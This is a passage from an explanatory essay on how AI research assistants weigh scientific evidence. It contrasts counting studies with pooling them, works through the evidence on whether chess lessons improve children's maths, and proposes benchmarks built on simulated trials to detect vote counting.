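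The stronger models succeeded partly because the prompt gave them the probabilities. In a smaller follow-up, the team replaced most of these with a verbal description of how dependent the reports were. Opus 5.5 then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 before. This is a harsh comparison because the exact answer used numbers that the prompt no longer included. Where three agreeing reports were worth 1.70 independent ones, Opus 5.5 gave them a weight of 1.86, a mild overcount. Opus 5.5 and Sol had reasoning turned on and Haiku 5.5 did not, so model size alone may not explain the difference between Haiku 5.5 and the other two.

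Real papers seldom state a correlation with other papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), which includes GPT-5.5 among its models, found that models gave too much credit to further reports from the same trial even when they could identify the shared origin. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models did strongly discount exact repetitions, but it warns that several AI agents using the same model or search index may provide much less independent information than their separate messages suggest. That warning applies to any assistant that divides its reading among several agents.

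### Counting and reasonable use of agreement

A model that becomes more confident when ten papers agree isn't necessarily counting votes, because independent agreement is real evidence. *Split the Labor* (2026) gives a formula that makes the difference clear. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + \sum_j \kappa_j \sum_{i \in B_j} \ell_i.$$

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true. Each $\ell_i$ measures how strongly study $i$ supports the claim, and is negative if the study counts against it. Studies that share data or another source of error belong to the same group $B_j$, and $\kappa_j$ is the discount factor for that group. For independent studies $\kappa_j$ is 1, so two equally strong studies provide twice the evidence of one. For four exact copies of a study, $\kappa_j$ should be 1/4. A vote count is the special case in which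 every study has the same strength and every $\kappa_j$ is 1.

The earlier three-trial example, with estimates of 0.9 from two trials of 25 people and 0.02 from one of 550, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the only two possibilities are a true effect of 0.3 and no effect. For a trial with estimate $Y_i$ and standard error $SE_i$, the strength of the evidence is then

$$\ell_i = \frac{0.3\,Y_i - 0.045}{SE_i^2}.$$

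This gives about +1.4 for each small trial and −5.4 for the large one. The total is about −2.6, so the evidence favours no effect by odds of about 13 to 1, although a vote count favours an effect by two to one.

If one of the small trials appeared in the search results as four papers and a model treated them as independent, the total would become +1.7. The odds would then favour an effect by about 5 to 1, without any new data. Discounting the four papers correctly would return the odds to 13 to 1 against.

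The formula also corrects the problem with nonsignificant results. In the thirty-trial literature, a significance count treats a trial with an estimate of exactly 0.3 as a "no", but the formula gives it a strength of +0.45. That is weak evidence for an effect, and thirty independent trials like it would together be overwhelming evidence.

The majority of papers and the weighted evidence usually support the same conclusion, so a model that sides with the majority could be counting papers or weighing them. The model is likely to be counting if its answer changes when a paper is duplicated, or stays the same when a much larger trial replaces a small one. Several models fail the duplication test in experiments with copied tables, paraphrases and split records. None of these experiments varies the size or quality of a study while keeping the number of papers fixed, so they don't show how much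 weight current assistants give in their prose to one large, careful trial against several small ones.

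## What an honest statement of the evidence contains

An assistant that has read the studies on whether chess lessons improve children's school results could give a verdict ("They don't"), the share of papers with each answer (41% "yes", 24% "no" and so on), or an estimate of the effect and how certain that estimate is.

The best argument for a one-sentence verdict is that people remember little more than a sentence. If the assistant doesn't write that sentence, readers will make one up from the details, and theirs may be worse. A verdict suits a parent choosing an after-school club, who loses little if it is wrong. But readers can't tell from a verdict alone whether it rests on one weak study or forty good ones.

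A distribution is useful to anyone who wants to know what researchers in a field believe or where they disagree. It also appeals to people who don't trust software to decide which studies are good, although assigning the labels takes plenty of judgment too. A school can't use it to predict the effect of introducing chess.

An estimate is useful to a head teacher deciding whether to replace 30 hours of music with 30 hours of chess, because the decision depends on the likely size of the gain and the chance that there is none. But an estimate takes longer to read, and a figure with two decimal places can make weak evidence look exact. The assistant also has to judge the evidence, which it may do badly.

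An estimate can still open with a one-sentence verdict, provided the wording matches the certainty, so readers in a hurry lose nothing. The full answer should state:

- the exact question that the evidence answers, including the people, the treatment, the alternative and when researchers measured the outcome;
- the size of the effect, with its interval;
- the certainty of the evidence and the main reason for that rating;
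- the best studies that point the other way, and why they did not change the conclusion;
- which sources the assistant searched, when, and how much of each paper it read;
- what may be missing, such as unpublished trials or papers behind a paywall.

Software can fill in the search details from its own log. The other items require judgment, and the certainty rating is probably the hardest to put into words people understand.

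### Standard wording for certainty

GRADE, the rating system described earlier, has standard phrases for each level of certainty. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020) set them out in *GRADE guidelines 26*. Applied to chess and maths, they look like this:

| Certainty | If there seems to be a benefit | If there seems to be little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | Chess lessons increase maths scores | Chess lessons result in little to no difference in maths scores |
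| Moderate | Chess lessons probably increase maths scores | Chess lessons probably result in little to no difference |
| Low | Chess lessons may increase maths scores | Chess lessons may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of chess lessons on maths scores | The same wording |

The guidance also has words for the size of an effect, such as "slightly" or "a large increase". This keeps size separate from certainty, so "may greatly increase" is a sensible way to describe a big effect in weak studies. None of the phrases mentions statistical significance.

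Some evidence suggests that readers understand summaries of this kind better. In *A summary to communicate evidence from systematic reviews to the public improved understanding and accessibility of information*, Santesso, Rader and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to the existing style of Cochrane summary or a new one with standard phrases and a table of numbers. With the new format, 53% understood the benefits, harms and quality of the evidence, compared with 18% with the old one. Nearly half of those given the new format still did not understand. The new format also changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the standard phrases contributed.

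One experiment gives a reason to doubt that impersonal phrases are enough. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but..."), the kind that all of GRADE's phrases express, had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The experiment's questions had right and wrong answers, unlike most questions about the size of an effect, so the finding may not carry over. But developers should probably test the wording on users instead of assuming that "may" will make them cautious.

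### The chess question in full

The tally came from the question "Does chess training causally improve academic performance in children?", which leaves out how much chess, compared with what, and when the children are tested. A school could use an answer to a narrower question, such as whether primary-school pupils who spend a year learning chess during school hours do better in maths afterwards than pupils who carry on as normal.

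The study closest to this question is a trial funded by the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity. *Chess in Schools* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2016) reports on 100 schools with 4,009 pupils in Year 5, who are 9 or 10 years old. The researchers assigned whole schools at random. In the chess schools, an experienced player taught 30 hours of lessons, usually in place of subjects such as music or PE. The pupils sat national exams a year after the lessons ended. The researchers found no evidence of a benefit in maths, reading or science, or among children poor enough to qualify for free school meals.

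*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) lists the effect on maths as 0.01 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.08, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.17.

That interval is wide for such a large trial. If the researchers had assigned the 4,009 pupils individually, the standard error would have been about 0.03. But they assigned whole schools, and pupils in the same school tend to have similar results because they share teachers and a neighbourhood. The trial is therefore about as precise as one with 625 individually assigned pupils. An assistant that reports only the number of pupils would make this evidence sound much stronger than it is.

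Lortie-Forgues and Inglis measure how informative each trial is with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The chess trial's Bayes factor is 0.41, so its result is about 2.4 times as likely if chess has no effect as if it has a benefit of the size they thought plausible. They treat any value between one third and three as uninformative. But how informative the trial is depends on the size of the effect. The trial had more than a 99% chance of detecting a gain of 0.38, which the main meta-analysis reports for maths, but only about a 12% chance of detecting a gain of 0.06, the average across the 141 education trials in their collection. So it is strong evidence against the effect that chess enthusiasts hoped for, but very weak evidence against a small one.

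The main meta-analysis is by Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* It covers 24 studies, with 2,788 young people who learned chess and 2,433 who did not. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, give its results with intervals:

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
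| Maths | 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| Literacy | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.37 |
| Maths in the English trial | 0.01 | −0.15 to 0.17 |

The two intervals for maths don't overlap, and chance alone would very rarely produce such a large gap. A precision-weighted average of the two results would be about 0.20, but it would only make sense if both results were sound.

Sala and Gobet doubt that their pooled figure measures an effect of chess. Only one of the 24 studies had an active control group, meaning that the comparison pupils also got a new activity, and that study found an effect of just 0.10. In the other studies, the excitement of doing something new or the teachers' expectations could have produced the gain. Research on music lessons makes this explanation more plausible, because the average effect there was 0.25 when the comparison children did nothing new and 0.03 when they had another activity.

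In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) later reanalysed the field with a single method. The figure for chess was 0.13 from nine samples, and 0.01 from the three that had active control groups, after a correction for publication bias. The reported variance implies a rough interval of −0.2 to 0.2 for the second figure, so it adds only a little to the English trial.

### The best evidence on the other side

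The most direct criticism of the English trial comes from Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*. Foley's listed affiliation is Chess in Schools and Communities, the charity that delivered the lessons. Readers should know about this affiliation, although it doesn't make the criticism wrong.

One of their objections is that the exams came a year after the lessons, so the trial could have missed a gain that faded. This is fair, so the answer has to say when the pupils sat the exams. But a gain that faded within a year would be of little use to a school that wants lasting improvement.

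They also suspect a ceiling effect, where pupils already score too high for the exam to measure an improvement. The average maths mark was 70%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and about half the pupils scored above 75%. A gain of 0.38 standard deviations would be about 7.6 points, and a pupil on 75% can gain up to 25. The ceiling may have hidden some of the gain among the strongest pupils, but it is unlikely to have reduced a gain of 0.38 to 0.01.

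Sala and Gobet later tried to supply the missing comparison in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017). In their first experiment, 233 Italian pupils learned chess, learned checkers or had only normal lessons, and the three groups did about equally well in maths, but the researchers did not assign classes at random. They did in a second experiment with 52 pupils, but it had only one class each for chess, the board game Go and normal lessons, so nobody can separate the effect of the game from the effect of being in that class. The chess class did somewhat better than the Go class and slightly worse than the class with normal lessons, but neither difference was significant.

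The strongest evidence for a benefit from chess lessons is probably a randomised trial in 16 rural schools in Bangladesh. Islam, Lee and Nicholas (2019), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Academic and Non-Cognitive Outcomes*, report better maths results in a national exam nine to ten months after the lessons. The result was less conclusive after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. *Chess Training and Skills Development for Primary School Students in Bangladesh*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, reports that exam scores rose by about half a letter grade, but that the rise was significant under only some methods of analysis. The project's own maths test, taken straight after the lessons, showed no gain, which is an odd pattern if chess teaches children to reason mathematically.

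*The Effects of Chess Instruction on Academic and Non-cognitive Outcomes*, a summary by the English charity Chess in Schools and Communities, reports a positive effect on maths in Bangladesh but leaves out that caution. An assistant that relied on this page could easily answer "yes".

*Your move* (Rosholm, Mikkelsen and Gumede, 2017) also tended to find gains in maths, among younger pupils in Aarhus, Denmark. But the schools replaced one maths lesson a week with maths taught through chess. The answer should mention this different treatment separately because a teacher could reasonably choose it.

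### The answer in place of the tally

Reviewers commissioned by the foundation gave the English trial their top score, and the foundation publishes its trials whatever the results, so neither bias nor selective publication is a large worry for this result. The main reason to rate it below high certainty is imprecision. If a difference of 0.1 standard deviations matters to a school, the interval includes both a benefit and a loss large enough to matter.

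Moderate certainty seems reasonable, though a stricter reviewer could choose low because the interval crosses the threshold in both directions. With a threshold of 0.2, the rating could stay high. The assistant should have this reasoning ready for anyone who asks, but the main answer can be short:

> Learning chess at primary school probably makes little or no difference to maths results a year later (moderate certainty). The best evidence is a randomised trial in 100 English schools. Pupils who had 30 hours of lessons scored 0.01 standard deviations higher than other pupils, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. This rules out the large gains that some earlier studies reported, but not a small benefit or harm. A 2016 meta-analysis of 24 studies found a gain of 0.38 in maths, but almost none of those studies gave the other pupils a new activity, so novelty could explain the result. A trial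 in 16 schools in Bangladesh also found better exam results, but only with some methods of analysis. A Danish study found some signs of a benefit from teaching maths through chess, which is a different question from teaching chess itself. This search did not include trial registries, so unpublished studies may be missing.

The software would add which databases it searched, the date of the search, and how many papers it read in full. If it had also searched registries, the last sentence would change.

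This answer has the same conclusion that Tay drew from the better-designed papers behind the Consensus Meter, but it gives a head teacher much more useful information. It also leaves the decision open. Kevan Collins, the foundation's chief executive, told The Independent that schools should be cautious about using chess to raise results but should not be put off offering it for other reasons. Half the pupils in the trial liked the lessons a lot, and only 8% disliked them.

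### How summaries overstate findings

A model can have all the right studies and still overstate what they found. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries turned findings about the people studied into claims about people in general, changed the past tense to the present, or turned results into recommendations.

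Most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts they summarised, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with summaries written by people (interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency is smaller than the odds ratio. For example, if 20% of human summaries contained a broad generalisation, about 55% of the models' summaries would, which is a little under three times as many.

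The newer models in the comparison tended to do worse than the older ones, so even though all of them are now old, it would be risky to assume that current models no longer have the problem. Training that rewards clear and helpful answers may encourage models to drop qualifications.

The journal article on the English chess trial is easy to overstate. *Does teaching children how to play cognitively demanding games improve their educational attainment?* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2017) reports "no evidence of an effect" on test scores. A summary could turn this into "chess does not improve children's test scores" and then into "schools should not teach chess". The first version treats a failure to detect an effect as proof that there is none and extends it from English pupils to all children, while the second adds a judgment about what schools are for.

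GRADE's phrases are also quite general and in the present tense, so by these criteria the first sentence of the model answer is a generalisation too. It is more defensible because it covers a body of evidence instead of one paper, and because "probably" and the certainty rating are meant to reflect how well the studies fit the question. An assistant should not use those phrases for a single abstract it has not assessed, where "pupils in this trial scored no higher" is safer.

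### Readers who mistake repetition for agreement

People, like some of the models described earlier, can give too much weight to repeated reports. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) ran four experiments in which people read several articles that supported the same conclusion. The articles drew either on different primary sources or all on the same one. People were about equally confident in the conclusion either way, even when they had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

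Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, suggest that people give too little weight to the independence of sources partly because they are unsure whether the sources really are independent. When the experiments made independence clearer, people gave it more weight. This is encouraging for designers, because an assistant could tell readers which papers share data.

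The chess literature shows how much this could matter. The 2016 meta-analysis appears in a journal article and in a conference abstract, Sala and Gobet's *Beyond the 64 Squares* (2016), and at least three papers from 2017 repeat its figures. A reader who sees "a moderate benefit" in five publications could easily count five findings. The English trial also has both an official report and a journal article. An honest answer would refer to one meta-analysis and one trial, and list the other papers under them as further reports.

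### False balance

An assistant that always gives the best studies on the other side could make a settled question look open. Suppose someone asks whether humans are causing global warming. In the count by Lynas and colleagues described earlier, four of 3,000 abstracts were sceptical, or about 0.13%. If the assistant included two of those four in a list of ten papers, 20% of the list would be sceptical.

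Printing the true proportion beside the list may not correct the impression. Koehler (2016), in *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, gave people a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Compared with people who saw only the count, these readers perceived less agreement among the experts and were worse at telling issues with strong consensus from the others.

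In the opinion piece *Consensus machines*, Hausfather (2025) argues that chat models lean towards mainstream science by default, and that a user has to try quite hard to make one cast doubt on climate change. Hausfather also points out that asking for the evidence against a claim changes the answer, and that retrieved documents can override what a model learned in training. False balance is therefore probably a greater risk in a tool that searches for papers on both sides than in a chatbot that answers from memory.

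An assistant should include opposing studies that could change the answer. The meta-analysis and the Bangladesh trial belong in the chess answer because a reasonable person might rate the evidence differently after reading them. A weak paper that disputes human-caused warming wouldn't change the estimate or the certainty, so it doesn't need a paragraph. If the user asks about it by name, the assistant should discuss it and explain why it has had so little influence. Because a model could wrongly dismiss a sound study for being unusual, it should leave a study out only for a flaw in its methods or data, never just because most papers disagree with it.

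### When to lead with an expert body

For some questions, it is best to begin with an expert body's conclusion. This applies to human-caused warming, because no single effect size can summarise the many kinds of measurement that support it. It often applies to medical decisions too, especially if the assistant has read only abstracts and the body has systematically reviewed the full studies. The assistant should name the body, give the date of its evidence search, and distinguish its findings from its recommendations, which also depend on costs and people's values.

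An official statement is not always an assessment of evidence. Islam and colleagues note that the European Parliament expressed a favourable opinion of chess in schools in 2011, and that Armenia made chess lessons compulsory. These facts are relevant to education policy, but they are very weak evidence on whether chess improves pupils' maths.

An assistant should report that a body's conclusion is out of date when later evidence could change the answer or its certainty, not whenever a newer study appears. The second Italian experiment, with 52 pupils in three classes, would not justify overruling anyone. The English trial carried more weight because it had random assignment, an independent exam and more than three-quarters as many pupils as all 24 studies in the 2016 meta-analysis combined. Its report came out the same year. If an expert panel had endorsed chess based on that meta-analysis,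 an assistant should have told readers about the trial as soon as it appeared. It could have given the panel's conclusion and date, then explained that the panel had not seen a large trial that found almost no effect.

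## How to test an assistant for vote counting

A test for vote counting needs questions on which a tally of studies and a careful synthesis give different answers. When the two agree, you can't tell from the answer which method an assistant used. If they agreed on 85 out of 100 questions, an assistant that only counted votes would score 85%, and would beat one that weighed studies properly but got 20 answers wrong by misreading papers.

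Researchers have already built parts of such a test. Naphade added paraphrased copies of documents, and Schuster and colleagues used invented facts so that models could not rely on memory. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reversed the wording of medical questions. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tracked how models' stated probabilities change as experimental results arrive. None of these studies appears to keep the number of papers fixed while varying the size and quality of the trials. The controlled test proposed below would do this, but nobody seems to have run it yet.

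### Building a literature with a known answer

A tester could build each item in six steps:

1. Invent a treatment, such as a memory supplement called "selorin", and check that nothing real has that name.
2. Draw its true effect at random from a known distribution, for example a normal one with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. Tell the assistant what the distribution is.
3. Choose how many trials there are, how large each one is and which ones have serious flaws, then simulate their results.
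4. Write each trial up as an abstract, and have a program check every number.
5. Ask the assistant whether selorin works. In a separate conversation, ask for an estimate of the effect, a 95% interval, and the probability that the effect is larger than some useful minimum, such as 0.2.
6. Compare the answers with two baselines, the majority vote of the papers and the pooled estimate.

The second step matters because an assistant that expects most supplements to fail could give a low probability for that reason alone. In the benchmark by Igoe and colleagues, exactly half the hypotheses were true, but leading models gave probabilities that were too low on average. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but made the models worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

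The fifth step is to ask in two ways, because an assistant might pool the results when asked for a number but count papers when writing prose. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found that models' use of evidence can depend heavily on the question. They told models a coin's probability of heads, then showed them new tosses. With one final question, the tosses did not change the answer. With another, which should have had the same answer, the stated probability counted for about as much as 54 tosses.

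Testers could test a finished product by uploading the abstracts as user documents, which Consensus and some other assistants can search. They should not post invented trials on a preprint server, where other assistants could retrieve them as real evidence.

### One literature and six changes

Suppose there are nine trials of selorin. Eight have 40 people per group, and their estimates are 0.46, 0.31, 0.22, 0.15, 0.08, 0.02, −0.08 and −0.20 standard deviations. The ninth has 300 people per group and an estimate of 0.32. Only the first and ninth results are significant, so the tally is two "yes" and seven "no", and the majority vote is that selorin doesn't work.

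The inverse-variance weights are 20 for each small trial and 150 for the largest. The eight small estimates add up to 0.96, so the pooled estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{20(0.96) + 150(0.32)}{310} = \frac{67.2}{310} \approx 0.22,$$

with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.33. Combining this result with the stated distribution of true effects gives a 57% probability that the effect exceeds 0.2. (The distribution also pulls the estimate itself down to 0.21, which is too small a difference to matter here.)

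The tester then makes one change at a time and asks again.

| Change | "Yes" share of papers | Correct estimate | Probability that the effect exceeds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.33) | 57% |
| Duplicate one paper | 20% | No change | 57% |
| Report the largest trial in four papers | 42% | Almost no change | About 57% |
| Add ten tiny, weak trials | 11% | 0.20 to 0.22 | 46% to 57% |
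| Add one large, sound trial | 30% | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.18) | Under 1% |
| Retract the largest trial | 13% | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.27) | 13% |
| Reverse the question's wording | 22% | No change | 57% |

The majority vote is "no" in every row, so a tester who recorded only the verdict would learn little from these changes. The estimates and probabilities are much more informative.

**Duplicating a paper.** The tester copies the paper with the estimate of −0.20. An assistant that treated the copy as a new trial and pooled everything would lower its estimate to 0.19 and its probability to 39%.

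In a harder version of the same problem, four papers with different titles and text report one trial. An assistant that treated them as four trials would raise its estimate to 0.28 and its probability to 98%. The correct change is almost none, rather than none, because a later paper may add something new. According to *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology*, readers can spot overlapping papers from their registration numbers, recruitment dates, sample sizes and author lists. A tester could include the registration number in some versions and only the matching dates in others, to see how obvious the link has to be for the assistant to notice it.

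**The ten tiny, weak trials** each have ten people per group, and the people measuring memory knew who had taken selorin. Their estimates average 0.10, and none is significant. A reviewer could reasonably include them, which gives a pooled estimate of 0.20, or exclude them, which leaves it at 0.22.

The tester also has to check that the assistant can tell weak trials from sound ones. Thelwall asked three open models whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods. Most of each model's usable answers were "yes" for every journal tested, and for one model the share was at least 97%. An assistant that finds fault with everything might correctly discount the ten weak trials but discount the sound ones just as much.

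One change adds **a large, sound trial** with 2,000 people per group and an estimate of 0.10. The result is significant, so the "yes" share rises from 22% to 30%, but the correct estimate falls from 0.22 to 0.13. This is probably the most useful of the six changes, because a vote counter is likely to become more favourable to selorin when the evidence has become less favourable.

**Retracting the largest trial.** The abstract has to state the retraction, because the paper is invented and no database lists it. Models seem to detect a clear label. Three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles got into Thelwall's comparison set by accident, and the models identified them as retracted in eight of nine cases when given the full text. But an assistant could mention a retraction and still use the result. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that penalises systems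 for citing retracted work as support without a warning. That score would be useful for checking citations, but it would not show whether the assistant's estimate had fallen from 0.22 to 0.12.

Yun and colleagues tested whether reversing a question's wording changes a model's conclusion. They gave eight models abstracts of trials from Cochrane reviews and asked paired questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The two answers reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. When they asked the positive question twice, the answers agreed only 76.2% of the time, so most of the disagreement came from randomness, and the reversed wording added about four percentage points.

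All six changes need this kind of repeat baseline. Without it, a 24% reversal rate after duplicating a paper could be mistaken for an effect of the duplication, when those models varied that much with nothing changed. The reversed question should also be an exact negation of the original. Some of the pairs that Yun and colleagues used were not. For example, one question asked whether studies show that a treatment is "good" and the other whether they show that it is "harmful", but studies could show neither.

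The test also needs literatures in which the tally is too favourable, or an assistant could pass by always answering "yes". Suppose six flawed trials with 20 people per group all find significant benefits, with an average effect of 0.75, and three sound trials with 500 per group average −0.03. Two-thirds of the papers count as "yes", whether the tally uses significance or direction. Pooling all nine trials gives an estimate of 0.03, and the sound trials alone give −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04.

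### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the average distance between the assistant's estimate and the true effect. Luck affects this score, because even a perfect reader can't know whether the nine trials happened to come out slightly high or low. The distance from the best possible estimate from those trials is a less noisy measure of how well the assistant used the evidence, so both scores are worth reporting.

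Another score is coverage, the share of the assistant's 95% intervals that contain the true effect. With 200 items, a perfectly calibrated assistant would usually score between 92% and 98%. Coverage alone doesn't penalize wide intervals, so an assistant that always answered "between −2 and 2" would almost never miss. The interval score counts both width and misses. For a 95% interval, it is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the interval missed the true effect.

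If the tester keeps only the simulated literatures in which the tally and the pooled estimate disagree, the ordinary 95% intervals for those literatures will no longer contain the true value 95% of the time. Intervals that also account for the distribution from the second step keep their 95% coverage, so the tester has another reason to tell the assistant what that distribution is.

For stated probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what turned out to be true (1 or 0). Lower is better. If an event's real probability is $q$ and the assistant says $p$, the expected score is

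$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The expected score is lowest when $p = q$, so an assistant can't gain by exaggerating or hedging. In the selorin example, the correct answer of 57% has an expected score of about 0.25. An assistant that used the "yes" share of 22% as its probability would have an expected score of about 0.37.

EDB-Bio, a benchmark by Igoe and colleagues, suggests how current models might do. It presents a hypothesis, such as that a drug makes a gene less active in one type of cancer cell, along with up to 16 results from related experiments. The model must give the probability that a further, unseen experiment supports the hypothesis. Always answering 50% would score 0.25 (lower is better), and neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6-Sol did significantly better than that. Both still gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three-quarters of the time, so their answers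 were not random guesses. A smaller model that the team trained on the task scored 0.18.

The team also checked whether models changed their probabilities by the right amount after each result. On average, every model overreacted. An untrained small model that answered without reasoning first did worst, with changes about eight times too large. A model could overreact because it counts votes and treats every paper as strong evidence, or because it misjudges how relevant each experiment is. Igoe and colleagues did not separate these causes, so their benchmark is the closest existing test of how models weigh evidence, but it does not test for vote counting.

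A regression can separate them. Li and colleagues gave models evidence about a coin, followed by 16 new tosses, and fitted

$$\text{answer} = c + a\,(\text{old share of heads}) + S\,(\text{new share of heads}).$$

The old evidence was worth $16a/S$ new tosses to the model. This number should have been 64 when the model had seen 64 old tosses. Across nine open-weight models, it ranged from 20 to 53 when the models saw the tosses one by one, and from 9 to 151 when they saw only the totals. It ranged from 58 to 67 when they first wrote out the counts as part of their reasoning. This suggests that an assistant may weigh trials better if it first puts their sizes and results in a table.

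The same method works for selorin. The tester creates many versions of the literature with the large trial added, keeping the size of every trial fixed and varying the results. The old evidence has a total weight of 310 and the new trial has 1,000, so $a/S$ should be 0.31. An assistant that gives every paper equal weight would have a ratio of 9, because there are nine old papers and one new one. These values are so far apart that even a noisy experiment should distinguish them.

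A fuller version estimates the influence of every trial. Let $u_i$ be how far the assistant's estimate moves when trial $i$'s result goes up by one standard deviation. The tester then fits

$$\log u_i = c + \beta_1 \log(\text{papers}_i) + \beta_2 \log\!\left(\frac{1}{SE_i^2}\right) + \beta_3\,\text{flawed}_i,$$

where $\text{papers}_i$ is the number of papers that report the trial, $\text{flawed}_i$ is 1 for a badly run trial and 0 otherwise, and $c$ can differ between literatures. A careful reader would have $\beta_1$ near 0, $\beta_2$ near 1 and a negative $\beta_3$. An assistant that averages the papers equally would have $\beta_1 = 1$, with the other two at zero. These targets assume that all the trials share one true effect. If true effects vary, $\beta_2$ should be lower, since random-effects weights are more equal.

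Raising one small trial's result by 0.1 should move the selorin estimate by only 0.006, which is too little to detect given the variation between runs, so the tester needs bigger changes and many repeats. Some changes should move a trial across the significance threshold and others should not, because an assistant that counts significant results will react only to the first kind. If the assistant ignores some trials, $u_i$ is zero and has no logarithm, so the tester would have to fit the weights directly.

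### Existing benchmarks for conflicting evidence

Three benchmarks test how models handle sources that disagree, but none could reliably detect vote counting, and one could even favour it.

ConflictScore, which Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed, breaks an answer into separate claims and labels each source as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. One version of the score is the share of claims that have sources on both sides. The other takes, for each claim,

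$$\frac{\text{contradicting sources}}{\text{supporting sources} + \text{contradicting sources}}$$

and averages this over all the claims. Lower is better in both cases.

The team tested the labelling on 2,293 examples, and it correctly identified whether there was a conflict in 93% of them. Of 50 errors the team checked, 28 were mistakes in the answer key. The team then asked three models to write short reports based on conflicting web pages. About half the claims in the reports had sources on both sides, and telling the models to be balanced made little difference.

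The second version of the score, where lower is better, is itself a vote count. If the labelling model counted the seven nonsignificant selorin papers as evidence against the supplement, the claim "selorin does not improve memory" would score 2/9, or 0.22, while the better-supported claim "selorin improves memory" would score 0.78. A carefully qualified claim could score zero, because partial support counts as support, so the metric rewards hedging. But of two unqualified claims, the one with more papers counted in its favour gets the better score. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge that the metric treats all sources equally and suggest weighting them by reliability.

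In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that the right response depends on why sources disagree. They collected 458 questions with about nine search results each, and annotators sorted the questions into five types: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research outcomes, outdated information, and misinformation. If a source is out of date, the model should use the newer one. If research findings conflict, it should summarise the different views neutrally.

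The best model in the study, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded in the expected way to 68% of all questions but only 36% of those with conflicting opinions or research. When it had to identify the type of conflict first, it responded as expected to 73% of the questions with such conflicts. These models are old, so current ones may do better.

The benchmark would detect an assistant that reported only the majority's view. But it would probably accept "two trials found a benefit and seven did not, so researchers disagree", which is still a vote count. It could also penalise an assistant that explained why the largest trial deserves more weight, since the team's list of errors includes answers with a strong bias towards one perspective. A neutral summary suits "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" better than another of the team's examples, "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?",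 because researchers can answer the paracetamol question for a given kind of pain by pooling trials.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, use the same five types of conflict in a benchmark of 736 examples. Their scoring system, CATS, checks four things: whether the model refused to answer if and only if the evidence was insufficient, responded in the way the type of conflict requires, cited sources that support its claims, and reached the correct conclusion. Training models to judge each document before answering raised their refusal scores from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1.

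CATS can't show whether a model weighs conflicting studies correctly, because the part that checks the conclusion leaves out all the examples with conflicting opinions or research. The dataset labels the quality of each source, but only roughly, based on its web address, so two trials on the same journal's site could easily get the same label. Some of the examples with outdated information might reveal vote counting, if most of their sources are old and wrong, but someone would have to separate those examples from the ones in which the majority is right.

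A fairly small addition could make any of the three more useful. For each question, the developers could record both the majority conclusion among the sources and the conclusion of a careful synthesis, then report accuracy separately for the questions where the two differ.

### Published reviews as answer keys

Simulated trials have a known answer, but tests on real questions must get their answers from another source. MedEvidence takes them from Cochrane reviews, and several newer benchmarks also rely on published syntheses. *MedMeta* (2026) uses the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses covering 2,250 studies, and *MetaSyn* (2026) uses 422 meta-analyses. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) compares its pooled estimate and interval with those of a human team. This is more informative than comparing verdicts, but the main test is a single meta-analysis with 12 effect sizes.

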